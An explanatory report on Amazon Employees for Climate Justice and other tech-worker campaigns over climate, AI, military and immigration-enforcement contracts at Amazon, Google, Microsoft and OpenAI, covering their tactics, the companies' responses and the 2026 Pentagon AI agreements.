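# Amazon Employees for Climate Justice and tech workers' campaigns over AI and military contracts

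## What Amazon Employees for Climate Justice is and how it differs from other tech-worker campaigns

Amazon Employees for Climate Justice (AECJ) is an organisation of Amazon corporate workers who press the company over its effects on the climate, their own work and the public. Its founders began organising over fossil fuels in late 2018. In November 2025 the group published an open letter that extended its demands to cover artificial intelligence (AI), including its use for violence, surveillance and deportation. Most campaigns by Google and Microsoft employees since 2018 have opposed particular military or government contracts.

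AECJ is independent of Amazon and is not a recognised union, so the company has no legal duty to bargain with it. But it is one of the few formal worker organisations at the big cloud-computing companies, according to Rosner-Uddin (2026) in *موظفو «أمازون» يواجهون سباق الذكاء الاصطناعي* ("Amazon employees confront the AI race"), a Financial Times article that the newspaper Al Bayan ran in Arabic. Workers elsewhere, including at Microsoft, have formed looser coalitions.

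### Members, votes and dues

The April 2026 version of Amazon Employees for Climate Justice's *AECJ Membership Agreement* requires every member to pay dues and divides members into three layers. Active members run the campaigns through workgroups that usually meet weekly, and only they can hold elected leadership posts. General members have less time to give but attend assemblies and vote. Sustainer members, whose positions at Amazon make involvement riskier, mostly just pay dues. They may join public actions but cannot vote.

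Active and general members elect leaders and vote on whether to go ahead with campaign actions and on major changes to policy and structure. The full assembly meets at least twice a year to hold elections and review the finances. Separate caucuses for members of colour and for white members meet once or twice a year to work on anti-racism. Members promise to keep one another's identities private and to keep organising tools off their work devices.

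AECJ describes its members as Amazon employees and says it focuses on "organizing corporate tech workers" and on solidarity with the rest of the supply chain, including warehouse staff. But not everyone who runs the group still works at Amazon. Eliza Pan, whom Truthout identifies as a co-founder, is a former Amazon programme manager and now AECJ's co-director, according to Rosner-Uddin. It is unclear whether the co-directorship is one of the elected posts.

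AECJ asks members to choose dues of between 1% and 2.3% of their total compensation. The top rate equals four hours' pay a month. Someone on $200,000 a year would pay $2,000 to $4,600 annually, a serious commitment from people who get no collective contract in return.

Rosner-Uddin reports that the group has more than 1,000 members and relies on donations. This is compatible with the dues rule, because the group's website also invites donations, and AECJ presents being "funded by and accountable to workers" as a goal. It is unclear how much of the budget comes from dues and how much from donations. As a rough estimate, 1,000 members each paying 1% of an assumed $150,000 pay package would contribute $1.5 million a year. If outside donations cover much of the budget, either AECJ's costs are high or many members pay less than the rule implies.

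### The open letter of November 2025

Amazon Employees for Climate Justice addressed the letter to Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, and to the "S-team", its senior leadership. The signers describe themselves as the workers who "develop, train, and use AI". They object to the speed and terms of Amazon's AI rollout but don't ask the company to stop building AI. They make three charges.

The first is that Amazon is abandoning its climate goals for AI. In 2019, on the eve of an AECJ walkout, the company pledged to reach net zero carbon emissions by 2040. The signers say its annual emissions have risen roughly 35% since then. They also point to plans for $150 billion of new data centres, many in drought-stressed regions or in places where the demand for electricity will keep coal plants running or require new gas plants. The $150 billion figure came from a Bloomberg report of March 2024 and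 covered 15 years, as Paoli (2025) noted in *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter*. By November 2026 Rosner-Uddin was reporting expected capital spending of about $220 billion for that year alone, most of it on data-centre infrastructure.

On jobs, the signers accuse Amazon of forcing them to use AI while it invests in needing fewer of them. Paoli reports that Amazon had announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts, some 4% of its corporate staff, a month earlier, which gave the accusation some force. Jassy had also said he expected to employ fewer people as the company made wider use of AI "agents", programs that carry out tasks by themselves. The signers describe higher output targets, shorter deadlines and orders to build AI tools for wasteful purposes. They also say Amazon is trying to get the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the US agency that protects most private-sector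 workers who organise, struck down as unconstitutional.

The remaining charge is that Amazon is helping to build "a more militarized surveillance state". The evidence for this varies in quality. For military work, the signers cite a collaboration with an "autonomous weapons software company". Amazon Employees for Climate Justice's *AI Open Letter*, a later copy with links, links this claim to a post about the defence company Shield AI on the public-sector blog of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing arm. Amazon itself announced the collaboration, but the description of the partner is the signers' own.

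To support their claim about deportation, they cite Amazon's role as a major cloud provider to the Department of Homeland Security and to Palantir, a data-analysis company that supplies Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The claim that Amazon "literally does power mass deportation" links to a 2018 MIT Technology Review article, which is old support for a statement about 2025. Amazon Employees for Climate Justice has since become more specific. Its *Campaigns*, updated in November 2026, puts AWS's recent contracts with ICE and Customs and Border Protection at $64 million.

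Much else under this charge has little to do with the military and is about concentrated power more than any one product. The signers list Amazon's lobbying, alongside Meta, Microsoft and Google, for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation; a $1 billion AWS discount for the Trump administration; a tool that lets police request footage from Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera business; and Jeff Bezos's control of The Washington Post.

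Three demands follow:

- **"No AI with dirty energy."** Amazon would run all its data centres around the clock on additional, local renewable power, stop building custom AI that helps oil and gas companies drill, and publish a detailed path to its climate commitments.
- **"No AI without employee voices."** Working groups of non-managers would have "significant ownership" over how their parts of the company use AI, or whether they use it at all. Their remit would also take in AI-related layoffs and hiring freezes, and side effects such as environmental damage.
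- **"No AI for violence, surveillance, or mass deportation."** The signers write that Amazon should not need to help surveil civilians in Gaza, work with AI companies that specialise in drone warfare, or support mass deportation.

The energy demand is the easiest to check. "Significant ownership" means more than consultation, but the signers don't say what would happen if a working group and a vice-president disagreed. The last demand is the least specific because it doesn't name a contract to cancel or define "surveillance", which could cover both a doorbell camera and an ICE database.

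### Amazon's reply and the number of signatures

Amazon answered only part of this. Its spokesperson, Brad Glasser, told Paoli that the claim about abandoned climate commitments was "categorically false and ignores the facts", and cited two nuclear energy agreements and more than 600 renewable energy projects. That does not refute the signers' point, because a company can invest in clean power while its emissions rise, and Amazon's rose 6% in 2024, partly because of data centres. On job cuts, Glasser referred to a memo by Beth Galetti, the senior vice president for staff, who called the current generation of AI the most transformative technology since the internet. Paoli quotes no reply on military work, surveillance, deportation or the working groups.

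By 1 December 2025, 1,039 Amazon employees had signed, and in November 2026 AECJ reported more than 1,200. People outside the company signed a separate statement of support, AECJ's *Let's Bring AI Hype Back Down To Earth*. It had 2,436 signers in late November 2025 and more than 3,600 by 2 December, according to *Amazon Employees Say Its AI Strategy Threatens Jobs and the Environment* (Shibu, 2025). A later copy of the letter puts the number above 4,000. The outside supporters include workers at Microsoft, Google and Meta.

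The employees who signed and AECJ's members are different groups, though they may overlap, and each numbers a little over 1,000. Signing is free and brings no vote. AECJ lists the signers by job title only. They include principal engineers, staff of Amazon's artificial general intelligence team, warehouse pickers and a Whole Foods cashier. Some are drivers for outside delivery contractors, so not all the signers are strictly Amazon employees.

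The signers are a tiny share of Amazon's 1.53 million workers. Even if all 1,200 held corporate jobs, they would make up only about a third of one per cent of the company's 350,000 corporate staff. It is hard to tell from these figures how many other employees agree with them. One senior employee told Rosner-Uddin that questioning the company's direction is taboo in Amazon's culture.

### The other campaigns

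Project Maven, a Pentagon programme begun in 2017, uses AI to analyse drone footage. After Google's part in it became public in March 2018, more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to drop the work (Fortune, 2018). Google maintained that the technology was for "non-offensive" purposes, but later chose not to renew the contract (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*).

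The Google Walkout of 1 November 2018 was much larger and was about sexual harassment policy, not AI. Organisers counted more than 20,000 employees and contractors who left their desks at offices in 50 cities (Segarra, 2018, *More Than 20,000 Google Employees Participated in Walkout Over Sexual Harassment Policy*). Their five demands included an end to forced arbitration in harassment and discrimination cases (a rule that keeps such complaints out of court), an end to pay inequity, and a public report on sexual harassment (Mobile Marketing Magazine, 2018, *Google employees down tools in support of Google Walkout For Real Change*). One organiser quoted by KQED also demanded a right to representation in meetings with HR.

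Microsoft employees wrote letters opposing the company's work for individual government customers. In 2018 they objected to its work for ICE, and in 2019 they called on it to cancel a US Army contract for HoloLens headsets. *Amazon's activist employees are sowing the seeds of unionization* (Colvin, 2020) discusses the HoloLens episode alongside AECJ's activism.

No Tech for Apartheid is a campaign by Google and Amazon workers and outside groups against Project Nimbus, the cloud contract worth about $1.2 billion that the two companies signed with the Israeli government in 2021. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) includes the Nimbus boycott among cases in which employees organise over ethics or standards, even without immediate harm. The campaign overlaps with AECJ's, since both target Amazon and the 2025 letter mentions Gaza, though not Nimbus.

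No Azure for Apartheid, which started in 2024, is the Microsoft counterpart to No Tech for Apartheid. Current and former Microsoft employees want the company to stop selling its services, particularly its Azure cloud service, to the Israeli military. Both campaigns use their names to accuse Israel of practising apartheid against Palestinians.

| Campaign | Employer | Year | Organisers | Object | Main demand |
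|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven protest | Google | 2018 | Employees, through an open letter | A contract, plus a policy on warfare | Cancel Google's part in Maven |
| Google Walkout | Google | 2018 | Employees and contractors | Working conditions | Change how Google handles harassment, discrimination and pay |
| Microsoft letters | Microsoft | 2018–19 | Employees | Individual contracts | Cancel work for ICE and the US Army |
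| No Tech for Apartheid | Google, Amazon | From 2021 | Workers and outside groups | A contract | End Project Nimbus |
| No Azure for Apartheid | Microsoft | From 2024 | Current and former workers | Sales to one customer | End sales to the Israeli military |
| AECJ's AI letter | Amazon | 2025 | A member-run organisation | Company-wide policy | Clean power, a staff say over AI, and limits on its use |

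### One contract or a lasting say

Google could meet the central Maven demand by dropping one contract without changing the rest of its business, and anyone could check whether it had complied. Amazon has no comparable way to satisfy AECJ. Ending the Shield AI collaboration would not address the group's demands on energy and employee voice, or most of its demand about violence and surveillance.

The contrast between AECJ and the Maven campaign is sometimes overstated. The Maven signers also made a lasting, company-wide demand. In the letter as Global News printed it, they asked Google to "draft, publicize and enforce a clear policy" that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. But Google's managers would have written and applied that policy, whereas AECJ wants non-managers to share in decisions about AI for as long as Amazon uses it. Amazon's managers would have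 to give up some of their own authority to grant that demand.

Each approach has its advantages. A company can give up a single contract fairly easily, but it can then sign another, and Google took on a new Pentagon AI contract in 2026. AECJ's broader demand is meant to address that weakness. However, it is a much bigger concession, and Amazon could more easily grant it in name only, by setting up an advisory panel, calling it a working group and ignoring its advice.

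Pi and colleagues analysed 43 disputes over AI and found that success was often partial, reversible or limited in scope. They advise campaigners to treat the implementation of a promised change as a separate stage that needs continued pressure after the first victory. For a demand like AECJ's, that stage would have no end date, so the dues, the elections and the twice-yearly assembly matter for keeping up the pressure.

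## How the campaigns put pressure on employers

Employees have leverage when they can create problems for a company that refuses their demands. The company might lose staff, get bad publicity, face trouble with investors or just have to spend a lot of managers' time on the dispute. Nearly all the campaigns use the same few tactics, and organisers tend to start with those that are safe and take little effort, then escalate if the company refuses.

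### Letters and resignations

An open letter puts little direct pressure on a company, because nobody stops work and managers can leave it unanswered. Its main effects are publicity and a rough count of how many people might go further. Amazon Employees for Climate Justice was modest about its 2025 letter, saying that enough signatures and public attention "may force Amazon leadership to respond in some way". The group also used the letter to recruit, by pointing signers to a form for people who wanted to do more.

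Letters stop working when managers doubt the signers will do anything else. In 2018 Google's engineers could credibly threaten to leave. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Project Maven, told the reporter Beatrice Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting have since weakened tech workers' position, and that companies think AI may replace some engineers. She also said Google shut down many of its internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven, which makes it harder to find signers. One researcher at Google said that in 2026 some staff didn't know colleagues had written a letter against the company's new Pentagon deal.

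Resigning puts more pressure on a company, because it loses someone it may struggle to replace. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, quit over the company's Pentagon deal in early 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). But a worker can resign only once, and the campaign then loses someone inside the company. Resignations may also put little pressure on a company that is already cutting jobs. Resigning is also much riskier for some workers than for others. Many US tech workers hold H-1B visas, which tie their immigration status to their employer. Sum, Konvicka and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Future of Tech Labor* that this makes it harder for them to change jobs or speak out.

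### From a shareholder resolution to a walkout

AECJ's campaign of 2018 and 2019 is the clearest example of escalation. Employees began by using the shares that Amazon gives them as part of their pay, since shareholders in a US company can propose a resolution for its annual meeting. The result is usually only advisory, but the board has to defend its position to investors in public. The risk for workers is fairly low because they are acting as part-owners, though whoever files the resolution can't easily stay anonymous.

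Twenty-eight current and former Amazon employees filed a shareholder resolution, GeekWire reported. They asked the company for a plan to reduce its dependence on fossil fuels and prepare for disruption from the climate crisis. At the time, Amazon had no comprehensive climate plan and didn't publish its carbon footprint, according to Amazon Employees for Climate Justice's *Who We Are*. In February 2019, two months after the employees went public, Amazon promised to disclose its footprint by the end of the year, BNN Bloomberg (2019) reported. It also set a goal, called Shipment Zero, to make half its shipments carbon neutral by 2030.

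AECJ says Amazon then asked the employees to withdraw the resolution. They refused. More than 8,700 workers eventually signed an open letter that went further than the resolution by calling on Amazon to stop working with oil and gas companies.

At the annual meeting in May 2019, scores of employees stood up while a representative read out the resolution. She asked to raise her concerns with Jeff Bezos, then chief executive, in person, but Amazon refused. The board opposed the resolution, which failed with 30.9% of the votes cast. CNN's *Amazon climate resolution gets relatively strong showing despite failure* (2019) compared this with an average of 25.7% for environmental and social resolutions between 2015 and 2018. AECJ calculated that the figure would have been 41% without Bezos's shares.

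That was a good result for a first attempt, but it is hard to credit the employees alone, because the two main firms that advise investors on how to vote had backed the resolution. A proposal at the same meeting to review Amazon's sexual harassment policies did slightly better, with 33.3%.

Shareholder resolutions usually fail. According to AECJ, no resolution that Amazon's board opposed had ever passed. The company may also keep a proposal off the ballot. In *Amazon Vote on Directors (Patricia Stonesifer)*, a notice on the website of the investor network PRI, investors objected that Amazon had omitted certain proposals from its May 2026 meeting.

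AECJ next planned a walkout for 20 September 2019, as part of a global climate strike, and more than 1,700 employees pledged to join. The day before, Bezos announced the Climate Pledge, Amazon's promise to reach net zero by 2040, at a surprise press conference. Amazon also released its carbon footprint for the first time. AECJ called the pledge "a huge win" but still walked out, because it also wanted Amazon to stop supporting the fossil fuel industry and end donations to politicians who deny climate change.

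### What the timing of the Climate Pledge shows

The date of the pledge is weaker evidence than it looks that the walkout caused it, because the United Nations was holding a climate summit the following week. The global strike came just ahead of the summit, and a company with a climate announcement would have had the same reason to make it then. Amazon had already promised part of the package, the carbon figures, in February. It is also unlikely to have put together a company-wide plan for 2040 in the few weeks after AECJ announced the walkout. Still, Trellis, a sustainable-business news site, credited the employees' activism with "a major role", and Bezos called the strike "totally understandable", Digital Commerce 360 reported.

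The events of the whole year are better evidence of the campaign's effect. When its employees went public, Amazon published no carbon footprint. Within about nine months, it had set a company-wide climate target. During that time it also asked the employees to withdraw their shareholder resolution, which suggests it wanted to avoid a vote. The campaign probably made Amazon act sooner, or promise more, than it otherwise would have, but it is unclear how much the walkout itself contributed.

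Amazon didn't agree to stop helping oil and gas companies drill, which would have lost it customers, and AECJ was still asking for this in its AI letter six years later. Day and Soper (2023) reported in *‘Listen to your employees’* that Amazon had also quietly abandoned Shipment Zero.

### The walkout of May 2023

AECJ organised another walkout in May 2023 with a group of Amazon employees who wanted to keep working remotely. They were protesting against Amazon's climate record, its order to return to the office three days a week, and about 27,000 layoffs. Komenda (2023), in *Amazon headquarters workers set to walk out over layoffs and return-to-office mandate*, reported that more than 1,800 people worldwide had pledged to take part by the night before, about 870 of them in Seattle. Day and Soper put attendance at the lunchtime protest in Seattle at a few hundred. Others had planned to join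 remotely, so a pledge count is a poor guide to in-person turnout.

The number of pledges was about the same as in 2019, but this time Amazon made no big announcement. Its spokesperson said the company had already explained its thinking on the office policy and was still working towards net zero by 2040. The organisers wanted zero emissions by 2030.

Amazon had grown greatly during the pandemic, and the people who pledged made up less than 1% of its corporate staff. The company had also just shown that it was willing to lose thousands of workers, so threats to quit put less pressure on managers, and employees had more reason to worry about protesting publicly. More than 20,000 workers had signed a petition against the office order, over ten times as many as pledged to walk out. The petition and the walkout had somewhat different aims, but the gap gives an idea of how many people drop out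 when a campaign asks for more than a signature.

### The Google Walkout

The Google Walkout of 1 November 2018 was much larger. The New York Times had revealed in October that Google gave Andy Rubin, a co-creator of Android, a $90 million exit package after finding an accusation of sexual misconduct against him credible. Rubin denied the accusation. Claire Stapleton, who worked at YouTube, emailed an internal list where women discussed their experiences at Google, suggesting that they do something about it. She and a few others started a shared document of concerns and demands, and the walkout followed within days, according to the Los Angeles Times (2019).

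Google employees left their desks at 11:10 a.m. local time. Fortune (2018) reported that organisers counted more than 20,000 participants, about 20% of the workforce. Contractors also joined, so the share of Google's own employees who took part was probably a little lower.

Besides their demands on arbitration, pay and a public harassment report, the organisers wanted a uniform process for reporting misconduct safely and anonymously. They also wanted the chief diversity officer to answer directly to the chief executive and wanted an employee representative on the board, according to a list published by the NYC Central Labor Council (2018).

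A week later Google ended forced arbitration for claims of sexual harassment or assault, which let employees take those claims to court (Conger and Wakabayashi, 2018, *Google Overhauls Sexual Misconduct Policy After Employee Walkout*). The organisers had also wanted discrimination claims covered, but Google didn't end forced arbitration for all employee disputes until February 2019, after more campaigning. It never gave employees a seat on the board, and it didn't make the diversity officer report to the chief executive. Those two changes would have given staff some lasting influence over how managers ran the company.

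A few lost hours hardly matter to a company of Google's size. Its managers had more reason to worry about a second walkout and further coverage of a payout that was already very hard to defend. Google also lost no customers by making the main concession. Campaigns against AI contracts usually have the support of a smaller share of staff and ask the company to give up revenue, so the Walkout makes their chances look somewhat better than they are. Some of the Walkout's organisers later accused Google of retaliation.

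### Signing by name or anonymously

Named signatures are more convincing than anonymous ones, because outsiders can check them and the signers are visibly taking a risk. Thousands of employees signed AECJ's 2019 letter with their names, then a novel tactic among tech employees, according to EcoWatch. In January 2020, 357 Amazon workers used their full names and job titles in a post criticising the company's climate record. Newcomb (2020) reported in *More than 350 Amazon employees risk their jobs to speak about climate* that Amazon required employees to get permission before speaking publicly about the issue.

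By 2025 AECJ had stopped publishing signers' names. It told signers that it would publish only their job roles and parts of the company, and only once at least 1,000 people had signed. It asked for contact details to verify that each person worked at Amazon and promised not to share them. "We understand why you're scared because we are too," the organisers told potential signers. They had some reason to be scared, because Amazon had fired two of AECJ's founding members in 2020 and its latest job cuts had come only a month before the letter.

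Listing job titles is a compromise between naming signers and giving only a total. The titles show that senior engineers and AI staff signed, and the threshold of 1,000 makes each person harder to identify. But a rare title in a small team could still reveal who someone is, and outsiders have to trust AECJ's account of its checks.

Anonymity didn't bring in more people. The 2025 letter has about 1,200 employee signatures, compared with 8,700 for the earlier one. But an appeal for named signatures might have done much worse, because the newer letter takes on the Trump administration and deportation as well as climate, and its signers had more cause to worry about their jobs.

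### Coalitions and the Anthropic dispute

When a company gives up a contract under pressure from its workers, a rival may take it, as Amazon and Microsoft did with the drone-footage work when Google left Project Maven. Organising across companies is one way to address this, and workers had an unusually good opportunity to try it in February 2026.

The Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's AI model, Claude, but Anthropic insisted on excluding surveillance of US citizens and lethal strikes without human involvement. Defence officials threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. They also threatened to label Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", which would cut off its sales to Pentagon suppliers, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026) explains. Anthropic refused on 26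 February. The administration then cancelled Anthropic's government contracts and applied the label, and within hours OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon. Anthropic sued in March.

On 27 February, AECJ, No Tech for Apartheid, No Azure for Apartheid and several unions published their first joint statement. They urged Google, Microsoft and Amazon to reject the Pentagon's terms and to tell workers about contracts with the Department of Homeland Security and its immigration agencies. AECJ's *Major worker organizations unite against dangerous AI demands* (2026) lists the unions as the Communications Workers of America (CWA), the Alphabet Workers Union, the Amazon Labor Union and a British union for Google DeepMind staff. The Alphabet Workers Union (2026) also includes United Videogame Workers.

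Only organisations signed this statement, and the figure of "700,000 workers" counts their members. Most of those members must belong to CWA, a large national union that mainly represents people outside the three companies. AECJ's own membership is tiny by comparison. Because a joint statement names only organisations, it carries almost no risk for individual members, but it also gives executives little evidence of how many of their own staff would act on it.

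"We Will Not Be Divided", a separate letter from individual employees of Google and OpenAI, came out the same week. Its organisers, who said they had no ties to any AI company, verified the signers and let them sign anonymously. When Engadget published *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*, more than 450 people had signed, almost 400 of them from Google, and about half were anonymous. The total was close to 900 by 10 March.

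The signers accused the Pentagon of "trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in" (Axios, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026). If each company knew that the other would also refuse, neither would have to worry about losing the business to it. But employees can speak only for themselves. Executives sign the contracts, and OpenAI's deal showed that the letter had done little to bind them.

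More than 100 Google AI employees also wrote to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, asking for the same two limits on Google's own model, Gemini, according to The Decoder. Dean was later among more than 30 Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees who filed a court brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity. His support probably influences executives more than a long list of anonymous signatures, but few employees are as hard to replace as he is.

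On 30 March AECJ, No Tech for Apartheid, CWA, the Alphabet Workers Union, United Videogame Workers and the Tech Workers Coalition turned to Congress, which was preparing to renew the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. They wanted it to stop agencies buying personal data from brokers without a warrant, and to ban the use of AI for mass surveillance and autonomous killing. Unlike a letter to a chief executive, a law would bind every company at once. But workers have much less leverage over Congress than over an employer that needs their labour.

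### Rallies with outside groups

The rally against Amazon's ties to the Department of Homeland Security took place outside the company's Seattle headquarters on Friday 13 February 2026. Common Dreams put the crowd at 200 to 250. NationofChange's *Seattle protesters confront Amazon over ICE contracts and surveillance ties* (2026) attributes that estimate to the organisers and notes that other accounts reported dozens. Ten groups were behind the event, including AECJ, No Tech for Apartheid, and immigrant-rights, climate and political organisations. It is unclear how many of the protesters worked at Amazon.

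Outsiders can add to a crowd without risking their jobs, while an employee who attends may run into a manager. But Amazon can more easily dismiss a crowd that includes outsiders as outside critics. The organisers handed out flyers with a link to AECJ to try to draw in more staff.

The protesters had planned three demands: that Amazon Web Services stop hosting ICE and Customs and Border Protection, that Amazon end its partnership with Palantir, and that its Ring business drop a partnership with Flock Safety, a law-enforcement technology company. Ring cut ties with Flock the day before the rally. Eliza Pan of AECJ called this "a big victory for every single person here" and said Amazon had known the rally was coming. A more obvious cause is the wide public backlash Ring had just faced over a Super Bowl advertisement for a feature that uses AI to search footage from a network of its cameras,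 though the rally may have added a little pressure. The other two demands, which had no similar customer outcry behind them, were still unmet when the rally took place.

When warehouse workers and drivers stop work, parcels stop moving the same day, so these workers could add pressure that engineers mostly cannot. Some have joined the campaign against Amazon's work for ICE. Matt Multari, a driver in Queens who organises with the Teamsters, spoke against that work at a May Day rally in New York, according to Mother Jones' *Amazon Powers ICE. Its Workers Aren’t Happy* (2026).

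## When employee pressure has changed decisions about AI and military contracts

In 2018 Google gave up a Pentagon contract after its employees protested. In April 2026 it signed a much broader one, within about a day of hundreds of employees sending a letter asking it not to. In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) offered an early explanation of why the first protest had worked, arguing that bargaining power depends on how well each side can withstand a dispute and how much it can harm the other.

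AI workers were in a strong bargaining position because they were scarce and hard to replace, although estimates of the talent pool ranged from 22,400 people to 300,000. Tech products need constant upkeep, so managers can't easily wait out a dispute, and a company that sells to the public is more vulnerable to bad press than a contractor like Palantir. AI workers also seemed willing to act together or leave. In a small British survey, 16% of those in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all tech workers.

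Belfield doubted that all of this would last. Universities were training more specialists, and a bigger workforce might be less close-knit. Few tech workers belonged to a union, and many had signed non-disclosure agreements. The paper came out when Maven was recent and Google was the main example, so later cases are a better test of its argument.

### Project Maven

In 2018, Google employees who signed a letter against Project Maven wrote, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war" (quoted by the magazine In These Times in its article *AI's Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State*). The number of signers grew from about 3,000 in April to roughly 4,000, about 4% of the workforce, and about a dozen employees resigned. The signers had asked Google to cancel the work. Google instead told staff in June that it would not renew the contract, and let it run out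 in 2019.

Google published its AI Principles the same month. They ruled out weapons and surveillance that violated international norms, but allowed other military work, such as cybersecurity and training. In October 2018, Google dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion over a decade (Superville and O'Brien, 2019, *Lawmakers to Trump*). Google said it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked some of the necessary government certifications, so it may not have given up much by withdrawing.

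There is good evidence that employees changed Google's decision about Maven. Managers defended the work in public, then reversed their position within three months, with no other obvious reason for the change. But the contract was worth only a few million dollars, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*. Google could drop it without losing much money, so Maven is a poor guide to what employees can do about a large contract.

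The Pentagon continued Project Maven with other contractors. Palantir took over the project, and Amazon and Microsoft won Maven work worth about $50 million between them, by Forbes' count in 2021. US forces have since used Maven to select targets in the Iran conflict, with support from Anthropic's Claude, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*. Employees got most of what they wanted if their aim was to keep Google out of drone warfare, but very little if they hoped to reduce the use of AI in warfare.

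Google's managers could change the AI Principles because they had written them. In December 2022 the company won a share of the $9 billion cloud contract that replaced JEDI. In February 2025, less than seven years after making its pledge on weapons and surveillance, it deleted that passage from the principles, citing "a global competition taking place for AI leadership".

### The Microsoft letters

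Microsoft employees tried the same tactic in the same period and failed three times. In June 2018, while the Trump administration was separating migrant families at the border, more than 100 employees asked chief executive Satya Nadella to cancel a $19.4 million contract with ICE. Nadella replied that Microsoft was not working on anything related to separating children from their parents, and that ICE used its cloud for email, calendars and documents. The employees objected to any work for ICE, but Microsoft kept the contract.

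In October, days after Google left the JEDI competition, an anonymous group of Microsoft employees asked the company not to bid either. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, replied publicly that the company would bid because the US military should have the best technology, and that employees with ethical objections could ask to move to other work. The employees did not stop the bid, and Microsoft won the contract in 2019. The Pentagon cancelled it two years later, after Amazon challenged the award in court.

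The third letter, in February 2019, was about a $479 million contract to adapt HoloLens headsets for soldiers. The signers, at first about 50 people and later a few hundred, said they had not agreed to develop weapons. Nadella told CNN that Microsoft would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected to protect their freedom.

Belfield's account explains part of the difference from Google. Microsoft had hundreds of signers to Google's thousands, and Microsoft depends more on business and government customers. Its contracts were also worth far more than Maven. Smith's offer of a transfer probably helped Microsoft too, because it gave unhappy engineers an alternative to resigning and cost the company almost nothing.

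### The terms of Project Nimbus

Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus in 2021 on terms that made it hard to give in to protesters later. Neither company may shut down its services in Israel or deny them to particular government bodies, according to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026). Israeli officials presented the terms at the time as protection against boycott pressure.

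Google could end its work on Maven by letting the contract expire. If employees persuaded Google or Amazon to cut off Israel's defence ministry, the company would have to break its Nimbus contract and face the legal consequences. Managers can also tell protesters that the company has no choice. The best time to protest is therefore before a contract is signed, but few employees know about the negotiations then. Workers published their first open letter against Nimbus in October 2021, months after the contract was signed.

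Such terms make a concession more expensive, but a company could still break the contract if keeping it cost more, and employees can oppose a renewal or the next deal. Google also disputes protesters' description of the work, which it has said is not aimed at "highly sensitive or classified military workloads". However, training materials leaked in 2022 indicated that Israeli ministries, including the defence ministry, could use Google's full set of cloud AI tools, among them face detection and object tracking.

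### Microsoft and the Israeli military unit

Microsoft had kept the right to suspend customers who broke its terms of service. On 25 September 2025 its president, Brad Smith, announced that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. This is the clearest concession on military AI since Project Maven, but employee pressure was only partly responsible for it.

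No Azure for Apartheid had been campaigning for more than a year by then. Hossam Nasr, a Microsoft engineer who helped start it, had organised a vigil for Palestinians on the company's campus in October 2024. In May 2025 Microsoft said its own review had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza.

On 6 August, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was using Azure to store recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls. Microsoft ordered an outside review within ten days. Current and former employees set up an encampment on its campus that month, and some occupied Smith's office. When Smith announced the withdrawal, he said the review had supported parts of the Guardian's report, and he thanked the newspaper.

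The timing suggests that the press influenced Microsoft more than the protests did, because a year of protest had produced no withdrawal and the article led to a review almost at once. The scope of the concession also suggests this, since Microsoft cut off the services that reporters had linked to mass surveillance but kept its other contracts with the Israeli military, which the campaign wanted it to end.

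But the reporters relied partly on leaked Microsoft documents and on sources inside the company. Leaking is one of the main ways tech workers put pressure on employers, so employees probably deserve some of the credit given to the press, though those employees weren't necessarily members of the campaign. The protests also made it harder for Microsoft to wait for the story to fade. Most likely, the evidence forced a decision and the protests sped it up.

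The Guardian later reported that Unit 8200 had quickly moved the recordings and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Amazon's Nimbus contract reportedly forbids the company to deny service to particular government bodies.

### The Pentagon agreements of 2026

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the War Department, announced agreements to put commercial AI on its classified networks. The department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists eight suppliers: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements cover networks for secret data and the most highly classified systems (Breaking Defense, 2026). The announcement gives the permitted purpose as "lawful operational use" and mentions no other limits.

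More is known about Google's terms, which the company had agreed to a few days earlier. They allow "any lawful government purpose", but state that the AI "is not intended for, and should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States, or for autonomous weapons that lack "appropriate human oversight and control". Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, told reporters that this wording has no legal weight, because it discourages such uses without making them a breach of contract. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, added that "appropriate human oversight" does not necessarily require a person to intervene between the choice of a target and the order to fire.

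Google also has no right to "control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making", and it must help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. Because classified networks are cut off from the internet, the company can't see what users do with its models there. OpenAI got somewhat firmer terms. Its *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes a ban on deliberately monitoring "U.S. persons or nationals", including with personal data bought from brokers, though the ban would not protect foreigners. The company also says it kept full control of its safety systems.

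More than 600 Google employees had asked Pichai to refuse all classified work. They included over 20 directors and vice presidents, as well as senior researchers at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory. They argued that only a complete refusal could ensure Google had no part in serious harm, because its staff would not know how the military was using the models. Google said it remained committed to human oversight and called the deal an extension of an existing contract.

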